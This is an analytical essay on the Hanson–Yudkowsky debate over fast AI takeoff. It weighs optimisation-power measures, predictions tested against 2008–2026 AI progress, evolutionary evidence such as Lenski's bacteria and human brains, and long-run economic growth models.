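If there are eight equally likely outcomes and a process reaches the second best, the baseline probability of doing at least that well is 2/8, so the process has done 2 bits of optimisation.

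The measured amount of optimisation depends heavily on the baseline, which is how likely the outcome was by default. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of proposed measures, compared getting a taco in Berkeley with getting one in a desert. Suppose a person wandering at random has a one in four chance of finding a taco in Berkeley and a one in a million chance in the desert. Getting one then counts as 2 bits of optimisation in Berkeley and about 20 in the desert. The commenter thought that working out those probabilities was "the entire problem, basically". To know how unlikely an outcome is by default, a forecaster must already know a good deal about how hard it is to bring about.

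The ranking matters just as much. Yudkowsky described a person who saves the world by flipping a switch and gives off a little waste heat in doing so. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* asked whether another mind might see only the heat and conclude that something trying to produce photons had hit the switch by accident.

Yudkowsky argued that treating something as an optimiser is justified only if doing so helps to predict it, after allowing for the extra complexity of describing its goal. If a coin always lands heads, there is no point in saying that it wants to land heads, because "it always lands heads" predicts just as much. But if a friend is driving to the airport, a passenger who doesn't know the roads can't predict the turns, yet can predict where the car will end up by knowing the friend's goal.

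A more serious objection is that bits don't measure difficulty. Another reader imagined a program that has to print ten million binary digits, all identical. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings are correct, so printing one counts for 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can do it. Far more strings would play as a pleasant song, so writing one counts for fewer bits, although it is much harder. Others complained that the measure ignores how many attempts a process makes and how long they take. By this measure, a fool who learns the password to an enormous bank account counts as a more powerful optimiser than Einstein.

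Yudkowsky replied that the string of identical digits seems easy only because a human sees the shortcut. It would be harder to find than the song for a blind search that could only check whether each whole string was right. He wanted bits to be a basic quantity from which people could build more complicated ones, such as a measure of how impressive a solution is. He accepted that nobody could calculate the exact figure for the vast majority of real problems, and compared the measure to other ideals of reasoning that people can only approximate.

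That defence is reasonable for a definition but not sufficient for a forecast. Whether an AI keeps improving depends on how hard the next improvement is for it to find. A count of bits gives the odds of finding that improvement by drawing designs at random, which no serious developer does.

Later measures still require the user to make choices. A ranking ignores how much better one outcome is than another, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposed giving each outcome a value and measuring it relative to the worst one. If three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 5 and 10, reaching the best counts as about 0.6 bits. Adding an outcome worth −1,000 that never happens raises this to nearly 1.6 bits. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, 2024) proposed scoring how well someone could predict, for example, a mouse's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a particular goal. The method can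 also handle unknown goals, but the user still has to decide which parts of the situation count as the mouse's decision and which as its target.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that no measure of agency can avoid such choices. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. To measure it, they argue, one must first decide where the system ends, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Without a decision about which goals are meaningful, even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could be said to have that temperature as its goal. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

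The choice of boundary affects Yudkowsky's argument because he defines recursion as an optimiser improving itself. When engineers in a laboratory use a language model to help build its successor, a boundary around the model makes this a case of people improving a machine. If the boundary also includes the engineers and their computers, the laboratory is improving itself, as laboratories have long done, but moving the boundary does not change how fast it progresses.

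A quantity that depends on a frame can still be measured. Speed depends on a frame of reference, and people measure it by agreeing on one. For AI research, they can agree to measure something simpler, such as how much computation it takes to reach a given test score, and none of the estimates of r requires counting bits. Agreeing on a frame is harder for Yudkowsky's account of history, which compares natural selection, human thought and AI. Nobody has found a shared ranking and baseline for all three, so his claim that they form one series remains an interpretation without measurements to support it.

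### Near and far thinking

Hanson also used psychology to explain why people trust grand theories about the future. In November 2008 he wrote about construal-level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that are unlikely, socially remote, or distant in time or space. He inferred that forecasters place too much confidence in simple theories of the distant future and neglect its details. He suspected that this also made them too ready to expect a worldwide conflict with a single, united enemy, which is roughly how many accounts describe an AI takeover.

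The evidence for the theory has since become much weaker. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026) tested it on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. The original study had found an effect of 0.92 standard deviations for distance in time, which matters most here. This means that the average person thinking about the distant future thinks more abstractly than about 82% of those thinking about the near future. Calderon and colleagues found an effect of 0.08, which lowers the figure to about 53%. The effects of physical distance and unlikelihood were close to zero. Social distance seemed to make people think less abstractly, but that result disappeared after a correction for a flaw in the answer options.

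Defenders of the theory replied that many of the participants had not been paying attention, so the question remains open. But even a large effect would have given Hanson's side little support. A general taste for abstraction would make people overconfident about growth modes as well as optimisation, and it would not show which of the two leaves out something important.

### The record from 2008 to 2026

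Eighteen years of AI progress are a better test than psychology. Yudkowsky listed several outcomes that his theory ruled out, and Hanson said what he expected. The first three rows of the table come from Yudkowsky and the rest from Hanson.

| View in 2008 | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| An AI will not improve itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stop | No AI has climbed that far mainly by its own efforts |
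| Programmers will not push an AI smoothly past that level without an explosion | AI has passed most experts at some tasks but not at others, and progress has been fairly smooth |
| AI will not consist of many specialists that trade skills and grow together | The leading systems are general, but developers share and reuse a great deal |
| Copies of human brains will probably arrive before hand-coded AI | Language models came first, and nobody has copied a human brain |
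| Entering knowledge by hand is a reasonable route to AI | Language models learned from huge collections of text |
| A single hand-coded AI is very unlikely to jump from almost powerless to overwhelming | No such jump has occurred |

Hanson's forecast about brain emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains, was the clearest miss. He expected them to take about two to six decades. That window doesn't open until 2028, so the date could still prove right, but he was wrong about which technology would lead. He had accepted the view of most older AI researchers that directly programmed AI was many decades away, and extending the trend of their field's slow progress worked badly. As the 2022 Astral Codex Ten post observed, machine learning advanced much faster than brain copying, which made Hanson's position less relevant than it had been in 2008.

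Hanson was partly right about knowledge. He admired Cyc, a project that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to enter common-sense facts into a computer by hand. Lenat believed that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little, and that a system with enough facts could eventually read and learn for itself. Language models do depend on vast knowledge, as Hanson expected, but they acquired it by learning to predict text, not from facts that people had written down as rules. Yudkowsky was closer to the truth when he argued that stores of facts are of little use without the ability to learn.

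Yudkowsky was also closer to right than Hanson about generality. He thought Hanson expected a large population of AIs, each with common sense only in its own field, though he warned that he might be misrepresenting Hanson's view. Yudkowsky argued that a human skill comes from many parts of the brain working together. An AI that could do biology research as people do it, but could not learn other jobs, would in his view be like a world economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs. Language models fit this argument fairly well, since the same model can discuss biology, write software and translate a contract.

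Yudkowsky's prediction about sharing did much worse. He observed that AI programmers in 2008 could obtain raw data but never bought "preprocessed cognitive content", meaning things another AI had already learned. Each new program had to do its own learning, so he expected improvements to stay inside one system until AI became very sophisticated. Developers today routinely download a trained model and build on it, a practice the PostTrainBench test depends on. Hanson's picture of skills passing between many projects has held up better, although today's systems are less specialised than it implied.

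The second row of the table matters most for the debate. Yudkowsky allowed only one smooth path, which led up to average human ability, on the condition that the AI either already used huge amounts of hardware or would gain little from more. Otherwise, he thought, a hundredfold increase in hardware might set off an explosion. This path resembles what happened more closely than anything else on his list, although he thought it less likely than the others. People built language models with enormous amounts of hardware and limited understanding of how they work, and the models became useful across many fields without taking over their own design.

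Yudkowsky's 2008 picture did not anticipate the early success of deep learning. He took that success as a warning that reality can be more extreme than the parts of his theory he is sure of. It supports his general expectation that AI could advance quickly, but it counts against the importance he gave to recursion, because most of the advance came before AI could contribute much to AI research.

Christiano's version of gradualism has done well so far. In the debate that the Astral Codex Ten post describes, he argued that AI which is mediocre at self-improvement would come before AI which is great at it. Today's coding agents fit the first description, since they help engineers build new models but still rely on those engineers. But he gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

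Neither man set a deadline for a sudden jump, so its absence by 2026 is compatible with both their views.

Yudkowsky would probably answer that AI has not yet reached the threshold that matters, which is doing AI theory as well as human researchers. Current models don't match those researchers across all of their work, so this answer is consistent with what he wrote in 2008. But it also means that most of the evidence collected since then can't count against his theory, because every year of smooth progress can be treated as a year before the threshold.

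The threshold is hard to locate because current AI is better at some tasks than others. Yudkowsky's list assumed that an AI would have one overall level, so observers could tell when it passed an average person and then a very smart one. But a language model may beat specialists at a difficult calculation and then misjudge which experiment is worth running. Because the threshold concerns AI research, the fairest test is how well AI does that work from start to finish, including choosing the questions and finding new methods. If AI matched the best human researchers at all of it, had ample computing power and still improved no faster for several years, Yudkowsky could no longer say that the threshold lay ahead.

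## What biological evolution shows

Yudkowsky's theory covers the past as well as the future, so it can be tested against natural selection, the optimisation process with the longest record. If his argument is right, the rare changes to the meta level should have made evolution much more powerful, and the brains of human ancestors should have kept improving without each step becoming much harder than the last.

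### The first takeover

When Hanson and Yudkowsky compared their views of history, Yudkowsky started with the universe before life. How common something was then depended on how often it formed by accident and how long it lasted. The first replicator, a molecule or group of chemicals, could also become common by copying itself. Yudkowsky imagined a molecule with a 10⁻³⁰ probability of forming by accident that then made ten billion copies of itself. Someone examining things at random would then be ten billion times more likely to find one.

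He thought the search that copying errors had started mattered far more than the number of copies. He imagined replacing a few tons of early replicators with a few dozen modern cells. The mass of living things would fall almost to zero, but evolution would have jumped ahead by billions of years, and the cells would soon multiply enough to make up the loss. Hanson measured progress by population and resource use, so by his measure this advance would at first look like a disaster.

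Yudkowsky called the replicator's spread the first takeover, and in *Surprised by Brains* he used it as a precedent for a second. In the essay's imagined dialogue, a sceptic doubts that human brains will transform the world, since animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without doing so. A believer answers that the first replicator had no precedent either. This shows that a long trend can break, but it doesn't help predict which innovation will break it, because a believer could have given the same answer about the first wings, which changed far less.

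### Sex, DNA and the fossil record

In *Life's Story Continues*, Yudkowsky treated sex as the clearest change to the meta level and DNA as another. DNA separated a cell's chemical work from the storage of its instructions, so the molecules doing that work no longer needed a shape that also suited copying. DNA is also copied more accurately, so a genome can hold more information before errors destroy it.

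Such changes are rare, but Yudkowsky did not conclude that they are weak or hard to find, because natural selection cannot look ahead. A mutation that would speed up evolution over a thousand generations dies out unless it also helps its carriers within the next few. Engineers can wait for a benefit, so they might find many improvements of this kind that evolution missed. One reader pointed out that the immediate and long-term benefits can coincide. Parasites adapt to their hosts, so parents gain at once from having offspring that differ from them, and this variation also speeds up evolution.

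Hanson turned Yudkowsky's account into a prediction in *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*. As he read it, new optimisation processes, such as natural selection and human culture, should have raised the rate of progress most, followed by changes to an existing process, such as cells and sex, and then ordinary innovations. He compared this ranking with five dramatic events in the fossil record, which Yudkowsky then classified.

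| Event | Billion years ago | Yudkowsky's view |
|---|---|---|
| First cells | 3.8 | Opened many new possibilities, and arguably changed how selection works |
| Bacteria-like cells joined in threads | 3.5 | Unimportant |
| Single-celled organisms with complex cells | 1.8 | Unimportant |
| Sexual reproduction (probable date) | 1.1 | Changed how selection works |
| Animals | 0.6 | Opened many new possibilities, but did not change how selection works |

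Hanson counted perhaps two of the five events in the middle group and none in the top one. He also judged the arrival of human culture far less noticeable in the fossils than any of the five. A reader disputed this, because many large North American mammals disappear from the record at about the time people arrive. Hanson accepted that fossils are a poor guide and concluded only that they do not strongly support Yudkowsky's ranking. His test is also weak because a list of striking fossils does not measure how fast life was improving before or after each event.

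Yudkowsky denied holding the view Hanson had tested. He expected most of the record to consist of ordinary innovations, some of them huge, that made others possible. He saw little change at the meta level between the first animals and the first humans. He claimed that if evolution achieved all this almost without recursion, an optimiser that could improve itself would go much faster. This version is more plausible but harder to test, because a major event now fits the theory whether or not it changed the meta level.

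His low opinion of complex cells also looks mistaken. A reader cited the biologists Nick Lane and William Martin, who argued in 2010 that mitochondria, which supply these cells with energy, let them make far more kinds of protein than simpler cells have the energy to make. If they are right, one of the greatest advances in the history of life came from a better energy supply, which fits Hanson's account of growth through many channels.

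### What the theory predicts instead

Yudkowsky's other answer, in *Should you expect more speciation after the invention of sex, or less*, was that fossils do not show how fast organisms adapt. A successful adaptation can reduce a population. Suppose a new kind of wolf hunts 20% better but needs 10% more energy each day. It will replace the older kind, but a limited supply of rabbits will then feed fewer wolves.

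Complexity is no easier to measure. Yudkowsky used the biologist George Williams's example of the liver fluke, a "simple" parasite whose life is more complicated than a frog's. It swims, burrows into a snail, reproduces there in several forms, waits on grass and becomes an adult inside a sheep.

Yudkowsky preferred to measure how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after conditions change. He expected sex to shorten that time and to let a species maintain more genetic information despite mutations. A reader supplied figures for both effects from a textbook by the physicist David MacKay. A population gains at best about half a bit of fitness per generation without sex, but about the square root of the number of bits in its genome with sex, or 1,000 bits for a genome of a million bits. Sex also raises the size of the largest genome a species can maintain from about 1/m bits to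 about 1/m², where m is the chance of an error in each bit.

The model is idealised, but it suggests that a change to the meta level can have an enormous effect that would not be visible in fossils. The model is much weaker evidence for recursion. Sex made natural selection faster, but faster selection has not produced a series of further changes on the same scale in the roughly one billion years since. In terms of Fermi's pile, each change to the meta level set off few others, so k stayed low. Yudkowsky can attribute this to evolution's lack of foresight, but then he needs evidence from outside biology for a high k.

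### Sixty thousand generations of bacteria

Biologists can measure the speed of adaptation directly in bacteria. Richard Lenski's long-term experiment follows twelve populations of *E. coli* that descend from a common ancestor and live on a small supply of glucose. Each day, researchers move 1% of every population to fresh food, where it grows a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. They freeze samples every 500 generations so they can later test evolved bacteria in competition with their ancestors. They measure fitness as the ratio of the two growth rates.

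Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, tested two curves that Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski had fitted to the first 50,000 generations. Here w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations:

w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431)

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

Both curves slow down, but the first can never rise above about 1.7, while the second, a power law, has no upper limit. Lenski and colleagues ran more than 1,100 new competitions using nine of the populations. Average fitness rose by 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000. The power law had predicted 3.9%, and the curve with a ceiling 1.3%.

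The bacteria were still improving, even though their environment stayed the same. This supports Yudkowsky's view that an optimiser need not soon run out of improvements. But the gains had become much smaller. Under the power law, fitness rises by 46% over the first 10,000 generations, but by only 1.7% over the 10,000 after generation 50,000. If each generation counts as an equal amount of effort, the exponent of 0.095 plays the same role as r, the returns to research, and it is far below 1. This shows that a search can keep finding improvements for tens of thousands of generations with returns much too low for an explosion. Bacterial growth is too different from software for the exponent to be an estimate of r in AI research.

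Wiser (2015) found that fitness followed the same kind of curve in Avida, a program in which digital organisms copy themselves and evolve. The slowdown may therefore be common in evolving systems. Yudkowsky had reasoned that constant selection would produce steady gains if good designs always had equally promising neighbours. Lenski's bacteria do not meet that condition, because a helpful mutation tends to help less when its carrier is already fit.

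The evidence for that explanation comes from measuring mutations separately and together. The slowing curve alone is weak evidence. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) compared different models with data from the same experiment and found that even models in which mutations do not affect one another could produce such a curve. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, showed that different definitions of fitness can change the apparent size of a mutation's effect, and even which of two mutants seems fitter. Lenski's group measures fitness per generation, while others measure it over a whole growth cycle, so the figure of 0.095 depends partly on that choice.

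In three of the nine populations, the mutation rate had also risen about a hundredfold. This is a change to the meta level, meaning how the populations evolve, because mutation is the first step in the cycle of natural selection. All three were fitter than the other six at every point Lenski and colleagues tested. The chance of this happening by luck at any one point is about 1%.

The advantage was modest, since two typical populations differed in fitness by only several per cent. But fitness was rising so slowly by this stage that a small lead represents a lot of evolution. An ordinary population at generation 60,000 would need about 40,000 more generations to become 5% fitter. If the lead was about 5%, a hundred times as many mutations had made evolution less than twice as fast. Yudkowsky had guessed that evolution would speed up only in proportion to the logarithm of population size, and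 a larger population also produces more mutations. The bacteria fit that guess fairly well, but such small gains in speed would make a feedback loop weak.

A higher mutation rate is not always better either. *Quantitative analysis of relationship between mutation rate and speed of adaptation* notes that a very high rate can lower fitness, because harmful mutations usually outnumber helpful ones. Another of Lenski's populations had unusually many mutations from a piece of DNA that inserts itself into new places in the genome. That population had the lowest fitness of the nine, although nobody has shown that the insertions were the cause.

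In perhaps the most striking change in the experiment, one population evolved the ability to eat citrate, a chemical already in the growth medium. This did not change the meta level. It fits Yudkowsky's point that an ordinary innovation can be very large. It also fits Hanson's objection that we can't tell how much an innovation will achieve from how "meta" it is.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky relied more on evidence from brains than from bacteria. His "flatline or FOOM" argument assumed that roughly constant selection had kept improving the brains of human ancestors, and in *Hard Takeoff* he added a comparison between species. A human brain is about three times as large as that of a typical primate of human size, and about four times as large as a chimpanzee's. If each equal gain in intelligence required ten times as much brain, the difference in size would be far greater. Four chimpanzees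 also cannot do the work of one human, so he attributed most of the improvement to better "software", meaning how the brain is organised.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky supported this with an argument about energy. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. When a mutation made brains more efficient, they could have shrunk, saving energy without losing ability. Instead, they grew. He inferred that extra thinking was still worth the energy it used, and that better organisation had made extra brain tissue more valuable. He admitted that this argument doesn't quantify the returns. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people do today, which suggests little recent pressure for larger brains.

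His argument from timing is weaker. He reasoned that if improvements had become ten times harder at each stage, later stages should have taken much longer. In his example, 3.2 million years passed between one fossil species and the next, and then 1.8 million before modern humans. But the dates mean little unless we know how much brains improved in each period. Yudkowsky raised this objection himself and relied instead on a graph of brain size, which looked to him like a straight line or a slight upward curve. Brain size is a poor measure of the improvement if, as he thinks, most of it came from software.

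Selection may not have been constant either. As human ancestors did more with their brains, they probably competed more through intelligence and less through strength. Yudkowsky conceded that selection on brains had almost certainly increased, perhaps by a lot. Stronger selection could have kept brains improving at a steady pace even if each improvement was harder to find than the last.

He replied with a result from population genetics. If a mutation gives its carriers a fitness advantage s in a population of N, its chance of spreading to everyone is about 2s, and the spread takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the spread takes 875 generations. With an advantage of 0.3%, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to 8,750 generations. If the benefit of each mutation had shrunk drastically, the evolution of brains would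 have almost stopped.

This is a good argument that the fitness benefits stayed substantial, but it doesn't show that the gains in intelligence did. Someone only slightly cleverer than their rivals may still win most of the mates or food. Yudkowsky accepted that sexual selection could exaggerate the rewards in this way. He thought it far-fetched as an explanation for the whole record, though he had no direct measure of how much intelligence each mutation added.

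Paul Christiano offers a different explanation for the gap between humans and chimpanzees, which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls the "changing selection pressures argument". Chimpanzee evolution was not mainly selecting for the abilities behind human success, such as making technology. Once selection favoured those abilities, they could improve quickly. AI developers try to make their systems useful from the beginning, so on this view there is less reason to expect a similar jump in AI.

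*Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* examines what would have to be true for Christiano to be right. Evolution may have overlooked an easy way for other animals to pass on skills. If so, small changes should make chimpanzees much better at it, even with brains of the same size. Alternatively, passing on skills may be of little use until a species is nearly human in other respects. The jump would then come from the nature of the problem, and AI developers might encounter it too.

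### Knowledge that outlives its owner

People can pass on far more of what they learn than chimpanzees can. Yudkowsky saw that this could weaken his argument, because no single brain discovered electricity and worked out how to use it. If larger populations or writing account for part of human success, better brains account for less of it. If shared knowledge explains most of that success, the difference between chimpanzees and humans is poor evidence that improving a single mind further would bring equally large gains.

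Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, used the same fact to reject the comparison between evolution and AI training. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden leap in AI ability. The animals of one generation together perform many billions of steps of learning. All of this learning is lost when they die, and natural selection keeps only a slight change in their inherited traits. A species that began to pass on this learning could therefore advance very suddenly, for a reason that does not apply to AI training.

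A simple model shows how sudden the advance could be. Suppose each generation learns 100 new skills and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. If it passes on nothing, every generation knows 100 skills. If it passes on 50%, the total eventually settles at 200. At 90% the total settles at 1,000, and at 99% it settles at 10,000. Better teaching alone can therefore lead one species to know a hundred times as much as another whose members learn equally fast.

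Yudkowsky answered that individual ability also matters. He thought chimpanzees that could transfer skills between their brains would still never understand linear algebra. He also doubted that humans had already gained most of what sharing knowledge can offer, since the printing press brought large benefits long after speech and writing. An AI could copy a complete skill exactly, which no teacher can do. In the simple model, the last few percentage points of sharing matter most, which supports him. But he acknowledged that the first small step from no sharing to some might bring most of the benefit.

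He also argued that if improvements to intelligence had become much harder to find, other species should have had time to catch up with humans. Natural selection has produced millions of poisonous species, and none has become dominant by having the best poison. Another possible explanation for the human lead is culture, since humans accumulated knowledge that chimpanzees could not acquire.

Language models learn from what people have written down, so they start with much of the knowledge that humans took thousands of generations to build. They cannot repeat the jump that humans made when they began to save knowledge, though they could still gain a great deal from copying skills that nobody has managed to put into words.

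## What farming, industry and research productivity show

Once people can pass knowledge down through generations, a larger population can add to it faster, and better techniques can feed a larger population. This loop is the longest-running example of human progress speeding up further progress, although it doesn't involve redesigning the brain. Economists have tried to measure it using estimates of past population and output.

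### Three growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, started from a history of world output by the economist Brad De Long. Nobody recorded output for most of that history, so De Long inferred it from population, assuming that most people lived close to subsistence. For dates before 10,000 BC, Hanson substituted newer population estimates, based partly on genetics, of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million by 750,000 BC. He then looked for a combination of a few exponential curves that would reproduce the 54 data points, and preferred a version with three.

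| Mode | Time for output to double | When it became the largest | Growth it brought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | About 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | Over 580-fold |

Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. To describe how abrupt each change was, Hanson combined an old mode x and a new mode y with the formula

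(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The faster mode takes over almost at once when a is large, but blends with the slower one for a long time when a is small. The best fit gave 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which helped farming and drew workers from it. With these values, farming's weight in the formula rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, which is less than three of its doubling times. Industry's weight makes the same rise in about 430 years, but that is nearly 70 of its doubling times. The world is still in the middle of that change, which is why output takes much longer to double than industry's 6.3 years.

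If the next mode is faster than industry by a similar factor, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, but this estimate depends on the formula. Hanson also fitted a plain sum of four exponentials, which had an average error of 1.8%, compared with 1.7% for his preferred formula. With the sum, output doubles every 15 years under industry, and its doubling time under the next mode could be anything from two and a half weeks to four years. When he fitted both formulas only to data from before 1900, the sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century and his preferred formula predicted 22-fold, compared with actual growth of 37-fold.

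### One accelerating curve

Other economists explain the same history without separate modes. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Everyone can use an invention once it exists, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. Kremer also assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that population grows to the limit that technology allows. These assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to its size. Each doubling then takes half as long as the last, and population follows a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date.

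Dividing Kremer's growth rates by population gives a simple test. If growth were exactly proportional, the last column would be constant.

| Year | Population | Yearly growth | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
| 5000 BC | 5 million | 0.034% | 6.7% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% | 0.3% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% | 0.6% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58% | 0.6% |
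| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 0.4% |

The rule works well from 1500 to 1960, while population grew sevenfold. It fails around 5000 BC, when Hanson's farming mode begins and growth was about ten times faster than the later figures imply. It fails again after 1960, as richer families had fewer children.

Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another after the last ice age. The Old World had the most people and, by 1500, the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This is the best evidence that population itself affects technological progress, but it comes from only a handful of cases, and the Old World also had more plants and animals that people could domesticate.

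Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, studied output instead of population and let the data determine how strongly size speeds up growth. In its simplest form, his equation is

growth rate of y = s × y^B

where y is world output and s is a constant. Growth is exponential if B is 0 and follows Kremer's rule if B is 1, but any B above 0 leads to infinity in a finite time. Using estimates back to 10,000 BC, Roodman put B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling then takes 68% as long as the last. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, so the next doublings would take 13 years, 9 years, 6 years and so on, and even an endless series would end by about 2060. Roodman's full model, which includes random shocks, gives a median date of 2047.

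He does not expect infinite output, which is physically impossible. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest. He thinks it could speed up greatly, most plausibly through AI, or collapse if growth destroys something it depends on. The 1960 forecast of an infinite population in 2026 is a reason for caution, because it also came from a hyperbola, and population growth has slowed since the 1960s.

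Recent growth has been slower than either reading implies. Hanson's preferred formula gives about 2.7-fold growth in world output between 2000 and 2019, but output only doubled. Under Roodman's simple equation, an explosion in 2047 would require growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, nearly twice the actual rate.

### How much the early data can settle

Hanson reported that the best-fitting hyperbola missed the data by 10% on average, far more than his own curves did. But his formula has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has only two or three, so his should fit better even if the extra detail is noise. Roodman's results still give Hanson some support. When Roodman fitted his model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a 10% chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it actually was. The rise of industry therefore looks like more than random variation around a smooth curve, though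 the evidence is not strong.

The estimates for earlier periods are much less reliable. In the online discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one participant fitted an equation like Roodman's to population before 1700 and estimated B to be between −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, so the data could not rule out steady exponential growth for the whole period.

Another participant replied that growth must have sped up at some point. If it was fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have given a 13,000-fold increase, but Kremer's figures show population growing only about 40-fold in that time. However, if the estimate for AD 1 is too low and growth up to 1500 was only twofold, the same calculation gives about 100-fold, which is not far from 40. Most of the evidence for acceleration between farming and industry could therefore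 be the result of one mistaken guess about the ancient world. The data after 1500 are better but include an unusual event, the arrival of American crops such as maize and potatoes in the Old World.

Hanson called the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor" in a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, where he expected growth to have accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 to 5,000 years ago, much as it did between 1600 and 1900. He cited finds of stone-tipped spears far older than archaeologists had expected, and of a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later villages. These finds are evidence against a sudden leap in human behaviour, but they aren't evidence for growth modes over a single curve, which would also predict early roots for farming.

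The two readings differ less about the distant future than about how much warning there would be. Roodman points out that Hanson's series of modes would also head for infinity, like the hyperbola, if each mode led to a faster one. But on a hyperbola, the growth rate rises visibly for decades before it becomes extreme, while Hanson's model allows decades of ordinary growth and then a change within a few years.

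### What set off farming and industry

Neither curve identifies a cause. In his published debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that a list of growth modes describes a pattern, and that changes in how people search for improvements could still lie behind it. Hanson took him to mean that writing had caused the speed-up of farming and scientific thinking had caused the speed-up of industry. Yudkowsky said Hanson had read too much into his view, since he saw farming as an object-level change that affected the meta level by supporting more people and more specialists.

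The dates count against the idea that writing triggered the shift to farming. *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory* places the lasting moves to settled life, farming, cities and states between 15,000 and 5,000 years ago. The earliest known writing dates from about 3300 BC, thousands of years after people began growing crops and some 1,500 years after the farming mode overtook hunting in Hanson's model. Hanson added that few people could write and that what they wrote did little for farming. He thought people had slowly learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. Writing may still have helped later growth.

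Hanson made a similar argument about industry. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without transforming the economy. He guessed that the new element was a network of specialists who shared what they learned, which only a large, dense economy could support. As weak evidence, he noted that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. The whole economy later grew at close to the same rate as the journals, as if a small, fast-growing part had eventually set the growth rate of the rest.

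His explanation is closer to Yudkowsky's than he allowed. A network of specialists changes how people make discoveries, and Yudkowsky's scheme puts specialisation alongside science in the layer of metaknowledge. Both could therefore accept that industry began with a change at the meta level. They would still disagree about whether calling a change "meta" helps to predict its size, because such networks grew out of ordinary gains in trade, transport and food.

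The economic historian Robert Allen gives a more material account, which a participant in the singularity discussion summarised. Expanding trade raised English wages, and England also had cheap coal, so labour-saving machines became worth inventing there first. Growing industry then paid for more research. In this account, high wages and cheap coal started the growth, and recursion kept it going. Historians still dispute the causes, and neither farming nor industry clearly supports a theory that ranks innovations by how meta they are.

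### How economists explain ideas

In older growth models, economists assumed the rate at which technology improved. Endogenous growth theory explains that rate by what people do, such as research or learning through practice. Its central observation is that ideas differ from other inputs. A second factory needs its own machines but can use the first factory's design. If doubling workers and machines doubles output, doubling them and also improving the design more than doubles it.

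In Paul Romer's 1990 model, the growth rate depends on the amount of research, so twice as much research should produce twice the growth. *Second wave endogenous growth models and automation* recounts the problem that Charles Jones raised in 1995: research had expanded enormously over the century, and growth had not sped up. Jones's solution allows ideas to become harder to find:

growth rate of technology = c × researchers / A^β

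Here A is the level of technology, c is a constant, and β measures how quickly the difficulty rises. If β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. Steady growth requires the number of researchers to grow at a steady rate, and in the long run technology grows at that rate divided by β.

Other economists have asked where ideas come from. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared invention to an agricultural research station that crosses existing plants to produce new varieties. Each successful variety can then be crossed with others. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* explains how this process could produce accelerating growth followed by steady growth. Early on, people can afford to investigate every promising combination, so the supply of ideas limits progress, and growth accelerates as that supply grows. Eventually there are far more combinations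 than anyone can test, and progress depends on how much people spend on research.

Yudkowsky doubted that growth data could confirm this theory. He also thought it failed as an account of thinking, because anyone who tried to build an AI around it would soon find out "how useless it is". He wanted a model in which a few ideas are very good and most are not. His criticism of recombination as psychology is fair, but an economist who needs only the limit on research effort doesn't need the theory to describe how people think.

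*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) later supplied much of what Yudkowsky had asked for, by modelling ideas as combinations of ingredients that vary in quality from one combination to the next. N ingredients allow 2^N recipes, since each ingredient can be in or out. If very good recipes are exponentially rare, the quality of the best one rises roughly in proportion to N, so a vast increase in possible recipes produces only ordinary growth. Finding the best of 2^N recipes is N bits of optimisation by Yudkowsky's measure, so this is a rare case where his measure fits an economic model.

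### Are ideas getting harder to find?

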